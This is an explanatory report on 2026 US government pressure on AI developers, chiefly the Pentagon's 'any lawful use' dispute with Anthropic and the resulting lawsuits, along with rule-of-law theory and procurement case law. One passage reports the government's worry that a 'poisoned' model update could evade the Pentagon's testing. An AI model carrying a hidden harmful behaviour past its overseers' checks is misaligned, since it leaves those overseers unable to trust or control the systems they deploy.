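# Government demands on AI developers over model access and usage terms, and the legal limits on them

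## How AI models are supplied, and where officials can apply pressure

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable ones and sell access to them. The United States government buys these models and also worries about them, and during 2026 it put pressure on the companies for both reasons. The Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for anything the law permits, and excluded the company as a supply-chain risk when it refused. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to prevent foreigners from accessing two models. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. Some of these demands were based on statutes, while others had no basis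 in any legal text.

What a demand can achieve depends a good deal on where the model runs and which kind of limit officials want the company to lift.

### How a model reaches its users

A finished model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and the software that runs it. Whoever holds the weights controls most of what happens to the model afterwards.

The most familiar route is the company's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and every prompt goes to those servers. The developer can screen prompts, close an account or replace one version of the model with another without anyone's permission. A programming interface (API) uses the same kind of servers, but the prompts come from another company's software. The developer can still cut off access, though it may know little about the people using that software.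 Companies open these routes separately. When OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, partners with government approval got them through the API and the coding tool Codex, with ChatGPT to follow, the DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports.

A developer that hosts its own model can also switch it off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export order on 12 June barring foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and had to disable both for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (post reproduced in Simon Willison, 2026).

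Government agencies often get AI models through a middleman, such as a cloud company that hosts the model and sells it alongside its other services, or a defence contractor that builds it into a larger product. The middleman then accepts the developer's conditions, and fixing a problem can take several parties. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the episode in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), her 27 August ruling on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, has also called itself the Department of War since September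 2025.

Developers have the least control over copies of their models on the government's own systems. Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security users, has reached the Pentagon through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025. Based on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut, Lin found that the company's role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change on its own, and updating it means training a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before it goes into use, partly by comparing its answers to realistic prompts with those people gave. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

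That leaves a new version as the developer's only way to change the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court on 17 March that the company was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His second declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk in model updates, and the government's lawyers then argued that the danger was a "poisoned" new version. Lin noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its records why its own tests would miss one. That point is fair on those records, although tests can miss behaviour that nobody thought to check for.

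### Three kinds of limit

An official who asks a company to remove its restrictions may have in mind the model's training, the software around it or the contract.

Training shapes the model itself. Judge Gregory Katsas gave examples in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September decision in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon in Anthropic's other suit. Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. Trained behaviour is part of the model file, so a copy on a military network will refuse the same requests even if nobody at Anthropic is monitoring it.

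Software filters outside the model scan what passes through it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene while it is happening. Claude Gov has a much more limited filter. It records risk scores for prompts, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything.

A usage policy is only a contract term that states what customers may not do with the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks out a target and fires without a human decision. Lin described this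 limit as "purely contractual". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it on Pentagon systems and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, so it would have to learn of a breach from somebody else before it could object.

Katsas saw a closer link between the contract and the model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". In his view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would fail to engage. Lin's finding concerned a copy already in place, while Katsas's worry seems to be mainly about what Anthropic might train into a model before delivering it. If so, the two judges were partly discussing different stages of supply.

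The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. Such a clause does not change how the model responds. The CDC's prompts failed because the agency had the commercial model, and changing the contract alone would not have made that model answer them.

### Where officials can act

The government's most obvious power is as a buyer, since any customer can refuse terms it dislikes. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The government's buying decisions also affect companies outside the dispute, because contractors build Claude into what they sell to agencies. After the government acted against Anthropic in February, one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched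 to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology through licensing, and under US law, releasing such technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter to Anthropic, and describes him as having in effect created a licensing regime that other developers might face later.

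Congress has passed no law that sets duties for every developer of advanced AI models, so no US regulator has one to enforce. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" in its place, made up of export controls, voluntary testing, procurement rules and interventions in individual companies. Officials in the European Union can point to the general rules in its AI Act when they make a demand.

Security agencies decide which suppliers the government can trust. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. An official finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, called a supply-chain risk designation, can shut the company out immediately. Any official can also criticise a company in public, which requires no statutory authority and may damage its business. Anthropic told the court that more than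 a hundred business customers contacted it in "fear, confusion, and doubt" about the government's measures, though those measures went well beyond criticism.

It can be hard for a company to tell who speaks for the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but Axios reported that he was the point of contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic. Unnamed sources told Axios that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved.

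One official can also threaten, in the same meeting, to ban a product and to compel its supply. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President require companies to put defence orders first, and make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

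### What form a demand takes

The form of a government demand matters because the company, and later a judge, must work out what the government ordered and under which law. A statute binds everyone it covers, and so does a regulation if the agency stays within the power Congress gave it. A contract clause binds only its parties. A letter to a single company has the force of the law it invokes and may explain very little. Anthropic complained that the June letter gave no specific details about the government's security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official did not confirm the letter came from the Commerce Department until after the company had published its statement.

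An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies. In June 2026 President Trump used one to tell agencies to set up a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, as Fortune (2026) reported. Later that month OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 and said it was doing so at the government's request.

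The accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September is softer still. It promises internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By 3 December the companies had agreed to deadlines, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

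Phone calls and meetings leave the least evidence. Hegseth delivered his February ultimatum in person, and the court learned its terms from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute.

Social media posts are public and instant, and their legal effect can be very unclear. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, blocked Claude, and State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

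The government's lawyers later defended a much narrower restriction than the one in Hegseth's post, telling the court that the formal designation left military contractors free to use Claude in work for other customers (law firm Wiley, 2026, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). Many of Anthropic's customers had probably read only the post.

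### Taking the executive to court

A US company that wants to stop a federal agency normally sues in a district court, the first level of the federal courts, where one judge hears the case. It usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency action that is unauthorised, procedurally defective or unreasoned, and it may add constitutional claims. Anthropic's suit named agencies and their heads as defendants, but not the President. Because a case can take many months, the company can ask early on for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that halts the government's action while the case continues. To get one, it must show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. The judge then reaches a final judgment, either after a trial or, if the two sides do not dispute the important facts, on the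 written record alone (summary judgment). A judge who rules for the company can cancel the agency's decision and issue a permanent injunction. The losing side may appeal to a court of appeals, where three judges normally sit. It can then ask all the court's active judges to reconsider the panel's decision (en banc rehearing) or ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

Some statutes require legal challenges to go straight to an appeals court. The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters, one under Section 3252, a defence procurement statute, and the other under Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company can challenge a Section 4713 decision only in the D.C. Circuit and must do so within 60 days. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March. Lin granted a preliminary injunction in California within three weeks. In Washington, the appeals court refused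 on 8 April to suspend the designation but agreed to speed up the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic lost there in September and petitioned for en banc rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not yet decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

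### Timeline, July 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into all Pentagon contracts for AI services. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
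| 27 February 2026 | Trump and Hegseth announce on social media that the government is cutting ties with Anthropic. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 4 March 2026 | Anthropic receives two letters designating it a supply-chain risk, under Sections 3252 and 4713. | Wiley |
| 26 March 2026 | The district court in California grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
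| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after an export order. | Anthropic |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. | Fortune |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic announces that the Commerce Department has lifted the export controls on its two models. | Willison |
| 27 August 2026 | The district court in California grants Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
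| 25 September 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. | MeriTalk |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign a voluntary AI accord. | Rugaber and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and the accord's signatories set dates for carrying it out. | CNA |

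## What separates a lawful request from an arbitrary command

Officials may legitimately ask AI companies for a great deal, and companies are quick to call demands they dislike arbitrary. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for centuries over what "arbitrary" means, mostly when discussing the rule of law, the ideal that rulers as well as the ruled should live under law. Writers disagree about much of what this ideal involves, but its basic requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), is that people in authority exercise power within settled public norms instead of following their own preferences from case to case.

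### What the rule of law requires

The English jurist A. V. Dicey gave "the rule of law" three meanings in his *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). First, nobody may suffer "in body or goods" except for a breach of law established in the ordinary courts. Second, everyone, from the Prime Minister to a tax collector, answers to those same courts for unlawful acts. Third, he thought English rights came from judges deciding real disputes, so a right usually came with a remedy. Dicey distrusted official discretion of any kind, because "wherever there is discretion there is room for arbitrariness". If losing a licence or a grant counts as suffering in one's goods, his principle would rule out most discretionary regulation of business today.

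In *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued that a government should be "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can predict how it will use force and plan around it. He compared general rules to signposts, and particular orders to telling people which road to take. He added that power can be legal and still arbitrary, as when a statute allows a board to do as it pleases. Citing a broad national security statute therefore does not, alone, show that a demand isn't arbitrary.

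In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined an inept king called Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists them. Rex can decide every case without general rules, keep his rules secret or apply them to the past. His rules can be unintelligible or contradictory, demand the impossible, or change so often that nobody can follow them. His officials can also ignore the rules he announced. The eight corresponding requirements are that laws be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and stable, and that officials follow them.

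Joseph Raz's 1977 essay "The Rule of Law and its Virtue" starts from the idea that law must be able to guide people's conduct. Its list of principles, which the legal review site Jotwell reproduces, overlaps with Fuller's and adds independent judges, fair hearings and accessible courts with powers of review. One principle is that particular orders should follow "open, stable, clear, and general rules". Under that principle, a letter may give orders to a single AI company as long as they are based on a general rule.

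In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), Jeremy Waldron argued that philosophers had neglected what ordinary people usually mean by "the rule of law." People who called for it at Guantanamo Bay, for example, wanted hearings for the detainees. Waldron proposed that government should not impose a "penalty, stigma, or serious loss" on anyone without providing an impartial tribunal, time to prepare, a chance to challenge the evidence, reasons that respond to the arguments, and some right of appeal. He noted that Hayek's chapter on law and commands doesn't mention courts, and that only one of Fuller's eight requirements, that officials follow the rules, comes close to procedure.

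The deepest disagreement is over whether legality requires only good form and procedure or also respect for rights. Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves good and bad purposes equally well. He accepted that a legal system based on racial segregation and religious persecution might in principle conform to the rule of law better than Western democracies do. McIlwaine's *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law* criticises this claim. The British judge Tom Bingham also rejected it, writing that a state that savagely persecutes part of its people does not observe the rule of law, even if detailed laws govern the transport to the camps. Raz worried that if the phrase covered every political good, it would no longer identify any particular fault. Fuller stood somewhere between them, since he expected even bad governments to hesitate before writing cruelty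 into public law. Raz himself later added that government should act with the "manifest intention" of serving the governed, as quoted in *Lost Virtue* (2018), a post on the legal blog Double Aspect.

Suppose Congress passed a clear, public statute, with hearings and appeals, that made every developer train its models never to criticise the President. On Raz's original account, the statute could be a terrible law and still fully satisfy the rule of law. It would fail Bingham's account, which requires the law to protect fundamental rights. An American court would not have to choose between the two, because the First Amendment applies either way. Form and procedure are therefore the main tests of how officials make a demand, and the Constitution protects the rights at stake.

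### The steel seizure of 1952

American courts usually begin by asking where an official's power came from. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over and run most of the country's steel mills because the steelworkers' union was about to strike. The government argued that this was necessary to avert a national catastrophe. The mill owners replied that the President was making law, which is the job of Congress.

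The owners won by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. But every justice who sided with Black wrote a separate opinion, and only Black and William O. Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Harold Burton, concurring, stressed that Congress had already given the President procedures for this kind of emergency, including one in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. The three dissenters thought the military and economic emergency justified the seizure.

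Later courts have relied most on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential action by its relation to Congress:

- A President who acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress is at his strongest, because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he has only his own powers to rely on. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on abstract theory.
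- A President who acts against the express or implied will of Congress is at his weakest. He can win only if the Constitution gives him the power and also denies Congress any say over it.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had passed laws about taking over private property and Truman had followed none of them. He called the seizure "authority without law". He wrote that nobody could know its limits, so the people it affected could not learn the limits of their rights.

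The hard AI cases will probably depend on how courts interpret Congress's silence. Government lawyers can argue that the President has room to act because no general statute governs advanced AI. A company can answer that Congress wrote detailed rules for excluding suppliers and controlling exports, and that officials who go around those rules defy its implied will. The company's argument seems stronger where a statute closely covers the same ground, but it may still fail, and Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim did fail. Jackson's categories also concern the President. An under secretary who phones a company's chief executive has no constitutional power of his own, only what Congress or the President has delegated to him.

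### Six questions to ask of a demand

The theorists' lists and the steel case together suggest six questions. No court uses them as a checklist, though American law has a doctrine close to each.

1. *Which law gives the official this power?* A company may do whatever the law does not forbid, while an official, on the usual view, may do only what the law authorises. It is therefore for the official to name the law.
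2. *Did a general, published standard exist beforehand?* The company should have been able to read in advance what kind of model or conduct would bring on the order.
3. *Has the official stated reasons?* Reasons allow the company to correct a mistake. They also help a judge to see whether the official applied the standard at all. Fuller believed that people who have to justify their decisions generally make better ones.
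4. *Did the company get a fair hearing?* It may come soon after the measure takes effect, if waiting would be dangerous. The more the company stands to lose, the fuller it should be.
5. *Can somebody independent overturn the decision?* Raz wanted courts to have that power. Double Aspect's *Administrative Law's Virtues and Vices* (2018) concludes that judges must then decide for themselves what the statute allows, without deferring to the agency, although Raz did not address that point explicitly.
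6. *Can the company refuse without unrelated punishment?* None of these writers has this on his list. It follows from Dicey's principle that the state may punish a person for a breach of law and for nothing else.

A company that refuses a binding order may face the penalty set by statute, but refusing a request should bring no penalty, only consequences directly tied to the request. For example, a government customer that cannot get the terms it wants may buy elsewhere. If it then has the company's taxes audited because of the refusal, it is punishing a company that broke no law.

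A binding order needs all of this, but a request needs much less because officials may generally ask for things. The main question about a request is whether the company can refuse in practice. The difficult cases are demands that officials call requests but companies feel they have to obey.

Waldron quotes a passage in which Fuller warned lawyers against turning every function of government into a court case and called adjudication an "ineffective instrument" for allocating economic resources. A purchasing officer choosing between two AI models for a payroll system hardly owes the losing supplier a trial. But an official who declares one of the suppliers a danger to the country imposes the stigma Waldron had in mind, and owes that supplier far more process.

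### One demand in three forms

Calder, a hypothetical company, has a model that finds security flaws in software. The Commerce Department wants Calder to stop serving customers abroad for ninety days.

In one version, the department sends a signed order citing a statute, also hypothetical, that permits temporary limits on exporting tools that meet a published technical definition. The order explains why Calder's model meets the definition. Calder can contest the order within ten days and then go to court.

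In another version, the deputy secretary phones Calder's chief executive on a Friday evening. Without mentioning any law, he says the department is worried and would be grateful if Calder cut off its foreign customers.

In the last example, the Secretary writes on social media that Calder is arming the nation's enemies and must pull its model by Monday to keep its contract with the veterans' hospitals.

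| Question | Order citing a statute | Phone call | Threatening post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Named, and open to checking | None named, and a real request may need none | None named |
| Published standard | Yes, the technical definition | None | None |
| Stated reasons | Yes, in writing | A vague worry | An accusation |
| Fair procedure | Ten days to respond | None | None before the damage |
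| Independent review | Appeal to a court | Difficult, since there may be no decision to review | Uncertain until the Secretary acts |
| Free refusal | Only the statute's own penalties | Unknown until Calder refuses | No, because the threatened contract is unrelated |

The order does best, but it could still be unlawful. If Calder's model falls outside the statute's definition, the statute gives the department no power over it. If Congress had written only that the Secretary may restrict any tool he thinks fit, the order would be legal, but Hayek would still call the power arbitrary.

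First Amendment law allows officials to persuade but not to coerce, and Calder cannot easily tell at the time of the phone call which the deputy secretary is doing. If the department has just learned that criminals are using the model against hospitals, Calder would want to know quickly, and a friendly call may do more good than a formal order that takes weeks. But if Calder refuses and the department then slows down Calder's unrelated licence applications, the call will look more like coercion in hindsight. The deputy secretary could remove most of the doubt with a short written note saying that the request is voluntary and that nothing will happen if Calder declines.

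The post is the worst of the three because hospitals and foreign customers may drop Calder over the weekend, before the Secretary has made any decision that a judge could cancel. Even if a statute would have supported an order to stop foreign sales, it would not justify taking away a hospital contract as a penalty for refusing.

### Four distinctions

Dicey and Hayek treated discretion and arbitrariness as overlapping, but most administrative lawyers now distinguish them. Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose. The American scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued in 1969 that modern government cannot do without it, that it helps officials do justice in individual cases, and that legislation can structure it. Discretion becomes arbitrary when an official ignores the purpose for which the law grants it. The classic example is the Canadian case of *Roncarelli v. Duplessis*.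 In 1946 Quebec's liquor commission, with the premier's encouragement, cancelled a Montreal restaurant owner's licence because he had posted bail for fellow Jehovah's Witnesses. The statute let the commission cancel licences at its discretion, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the owner in 1959. Justice Ivan Rand wrote that no statute gives an official unlimited discretion to use for irrelevant purposes. *Legality as Reason* (Walters, 2010) examines the case alongside Dicey's work.

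The law that governs whether the Pentagon may analyse foreign communications with an AI model is also separate from the law that governs whether it may make a company supply that model. The phrase "any lawful use" covers only how the model is used. A buyer may propose such a clause, and a seller may normally turn down the sale. Conversely, a valid order can stop Calder from serving its foreign customers even though they break no law by checking their own software.

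Whether a demand is lawful is a separate question from whether it is wise. Raz treated honest mistakes about the public interest as ordinary politics, not breaches of the rule of law, and a judge can uphold an order without endorsing it. Truman may have been right that the army needed steel, but the Supreme Court still held in 1952 that he had no authority to seize the mills.

"Arbitrary" has two meanings. Philosophers use it to describe a kind of power. John Locke, writing in 1689, contrasted rule by standing, published laws with rule by sudden decrees, under which nobody knows what the ruler will want next. In the Administrative Procedure Act, "arbitrary and capricious" describes a decision in which the agency failed to consider what mattered or to give a genuine, reasoned justification. An agency with almost unlimited power can pass this test by writing a well-reasoned decision, while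 an agency that applies a clear, published rule can fail it by explaining itself badly. A company that wins under the Act has therefore not shown that it was subject to arbitrary power in Locke's sense, and the agency can often make the same decision again with better reasons.

### Emergencies and secrecy

All this assumes that lawmakers can write suitable rules in advance. The most serious objection is that they cannot do this for emergencies. Locke accepted this objection, although he disliked sudden decrees. In his *Second Treatise* he defended prerogative, the power to act for the public good without the law's direction and occasionally against it. He argued that legislatures are slow, are not always in session, and cannot foresee everything. He gave the example of pulling down an innocent person's house to stop a fire next door.

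The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule gave the argument its modern form in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). In their view, legislatures and courts lack the information and speed to manage a crisis, so they hand power to the executive and later do little to restrain it. Politics restrains a President instead, through elections, public opinion and the need to be believed.

The argument for executive discretion applies unusually well to AI. A developer may discover a dangerous ability only after training a model, so Congress could hardly have listed it in a statute. The government may know from a secret source that a hostile state has obtained the model, and a detailed letter to the company could expose that source. Anthropic complained that the export order of June 2026 was vague, but an official could reply that it was not safe to send specifics. And if the threat is real,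 ninety days of hearings would make the order pointless.

Legislatures can make law for an emergency without foreseeing it. They can decide who may act, what that person must find, how long the measure lasts and who reviews it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this approach back to Machiavelli's account of the Roman dictator, and many governments used it during the Covid-19 pandemic. One known risk is that looser emergency rules may spread into ordinary government. In the steel case, Burton argued that Congress had already set procedures for the emergency, and that the emergency did not excuse the President from using them.

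The need for speed is a weaker argument against judicial review than the need for secrecy, because courts can review an action after the government takes it. Truman held the steel mills while the case went through the courts, and the Supreme Court decided it less than eight weeks after the seizure. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction within weeks of suing. When evidence is classified, judges can read it in private, but a company that cannot see the evidence cannot correct it, and a judge who hears only one side may miss the mistake. Giving the company an unclassified summary, or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance, partly solves this problem.

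Posner and Vermeule would say that officials ignore such arrangements when the stakes are high enough, and that political pressure is what actually constrains them. That may sometimes be true. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after eighteen days, and the company's public complaint may have helped. But political pressure depends on publicity, and voters never hear about most phone calls. They may also not care much if the government mistreats one unpopular company. Jackson also worried that emergency powers tend to produce emergencies, since an official who gains power by declaring one has a reason to keep finding them.

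Sometimes no law fits and somebody has to act anyway. Locke left the people to judge those cases. British practice was more definite. Parliament could pass an Act of Indemnity to excuse officials who had broken the law in a crisis. The official has to admit what he did and ask the legislature to forgive it, so the illegal act does not quietly become a precedent for later officials.

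## The government as customer: the dispute over "any lawful use"

The government needs far less legal authority to stop buying a company's products than President Truman needed to seize a steel mill. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), several steel companies challenged the minimum wages that Secretary of Labor Frances Perkins had set for firms selling to the government, arguing that she had misread the statute. The Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether she had. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government, like any private business, may "determine those with whom it will deal" and fix the terms on which it buys. The companies had no right to a government contract, so they had lost nothing that a court could protect.

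Congress has since narrowed that freedom. In 1952 it let companies challenge wage decisions of this kind in court, and federal buyers must now follow detailed rules on competition. Still, a company that dislikes a proposed term usually has no remedy except to decline the contract.

Courts are stricter when officials use a purchase to control something they are not buying. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The D.C. Circuit struck the order down the next year because it amounted to labour regulation and conflicted with the labour law Congress had passed.

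The Constitution also bars the government from withholding a benefit, even one it was free to refuse, because someone will not give up a constitutional right. This is the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, and the leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would drive away the sex workers they were trying to help. The Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may specify what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. He reasoned that the condition did this because a group could hardly profess a belief while spending federal money and disown it the rest of the time.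 Roberts admitted that the line is hard to draw, partly because officials can redefine a programme to include any condition.

That case concerned grants. The Court had already held in 1996 that the First Amendment also protects government contractors, although courts give officials more room when they are managing a contract than when they are regulating the public.

### From Claude Gov to the refusal

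American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, describes Claude Gov as a version trained to handle classified material that the commercial models might refuse. According to the company, the Pentagon did not object to the usage policy's two lasting limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and expanded its use of Claude.

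The government seemed to be gaining trust in the company. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, approved Claude for their most sensitive unclassified cloud work. The July agreement, worth up to $200 million, was meant to bring AI into work across the department. In August, GSA and Anthropic announced that Claude Gov would be available to all three branches of government.

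The dispute began over GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon service meant to give commercial AI models to its three million military and civilian staff. When Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss adding Claude in September 2025, the Pentagon insisted for the first time, by Anthropic's account, that it and its contractors and subcontractors be able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

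From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes or describes much of this correspondence. Amodei wrote that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On 15 January he sent a detailed proposal, which he said came from knowing how the models behave and not from "second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. In one email Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Judge Rita Lin found the private exchanges respectful throughout. Amodei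 offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth had meanwhile made the demand general. His 9 January memorandum to senior leaders of the Department of War (2026) gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put the "any lawful use" language into contracts. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wanted the newest models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. He argued that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

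The memorandum compares well with a demand aimed at one company because it sets a general rule for all vendors and was announced in advance. It is also an instruction to Hegseth's own staff and does not bind any company that has not agreed to the term. But it is awkward for the Pentagon that it was asking to rewrite terms it had accepted for nearly a year.

Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against governments' misuse of AI, including in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying he would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both complained about the publicity in their emails.

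At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, he did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or compromised. He then delivered his three-day ultimatum, threatening either to exclude the company or to compel it to supply Claude.

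Anthropic refused on 26 February, almost a full day before the deadline. Amodei (2026) explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but he said current models were not reliable enough for them and the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve their reliability. He called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He concluded that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", but would keep its models available on the terms it had proposed for as long as the military needed them.

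### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's argument begins with democratic accountability. Voters can remove a President, and Congress can question his Defense Secretary, but neither can dismiss a software company's chief executive. If every supplier could choose which lawful missions its products served, military policy would depend partly on suppliers' private convictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, expressed this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He wrote that "those most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war.

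Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but disputed that this justified the clause. Deciding whether to carry out an operation is different from deciding what a particular company must sell for it, and officials still made every military decision under the old restrictions. A seller's limit would interfere with policy much more if the military had no alternative, and Hegseth said it had many. But replacing a model that contractors have built into their systems is slow, so the Pentagon may have depended on Claude more in the short run than his remark suggests.

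Another premise is that the law already rules out the uses Anthropic feared. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael complained of terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". An "any lawful use" clause leaves every legal prohibition in place. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and a 1978 statute generally requires a court order to wiretap people in the United States for intelligence purposes. A Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

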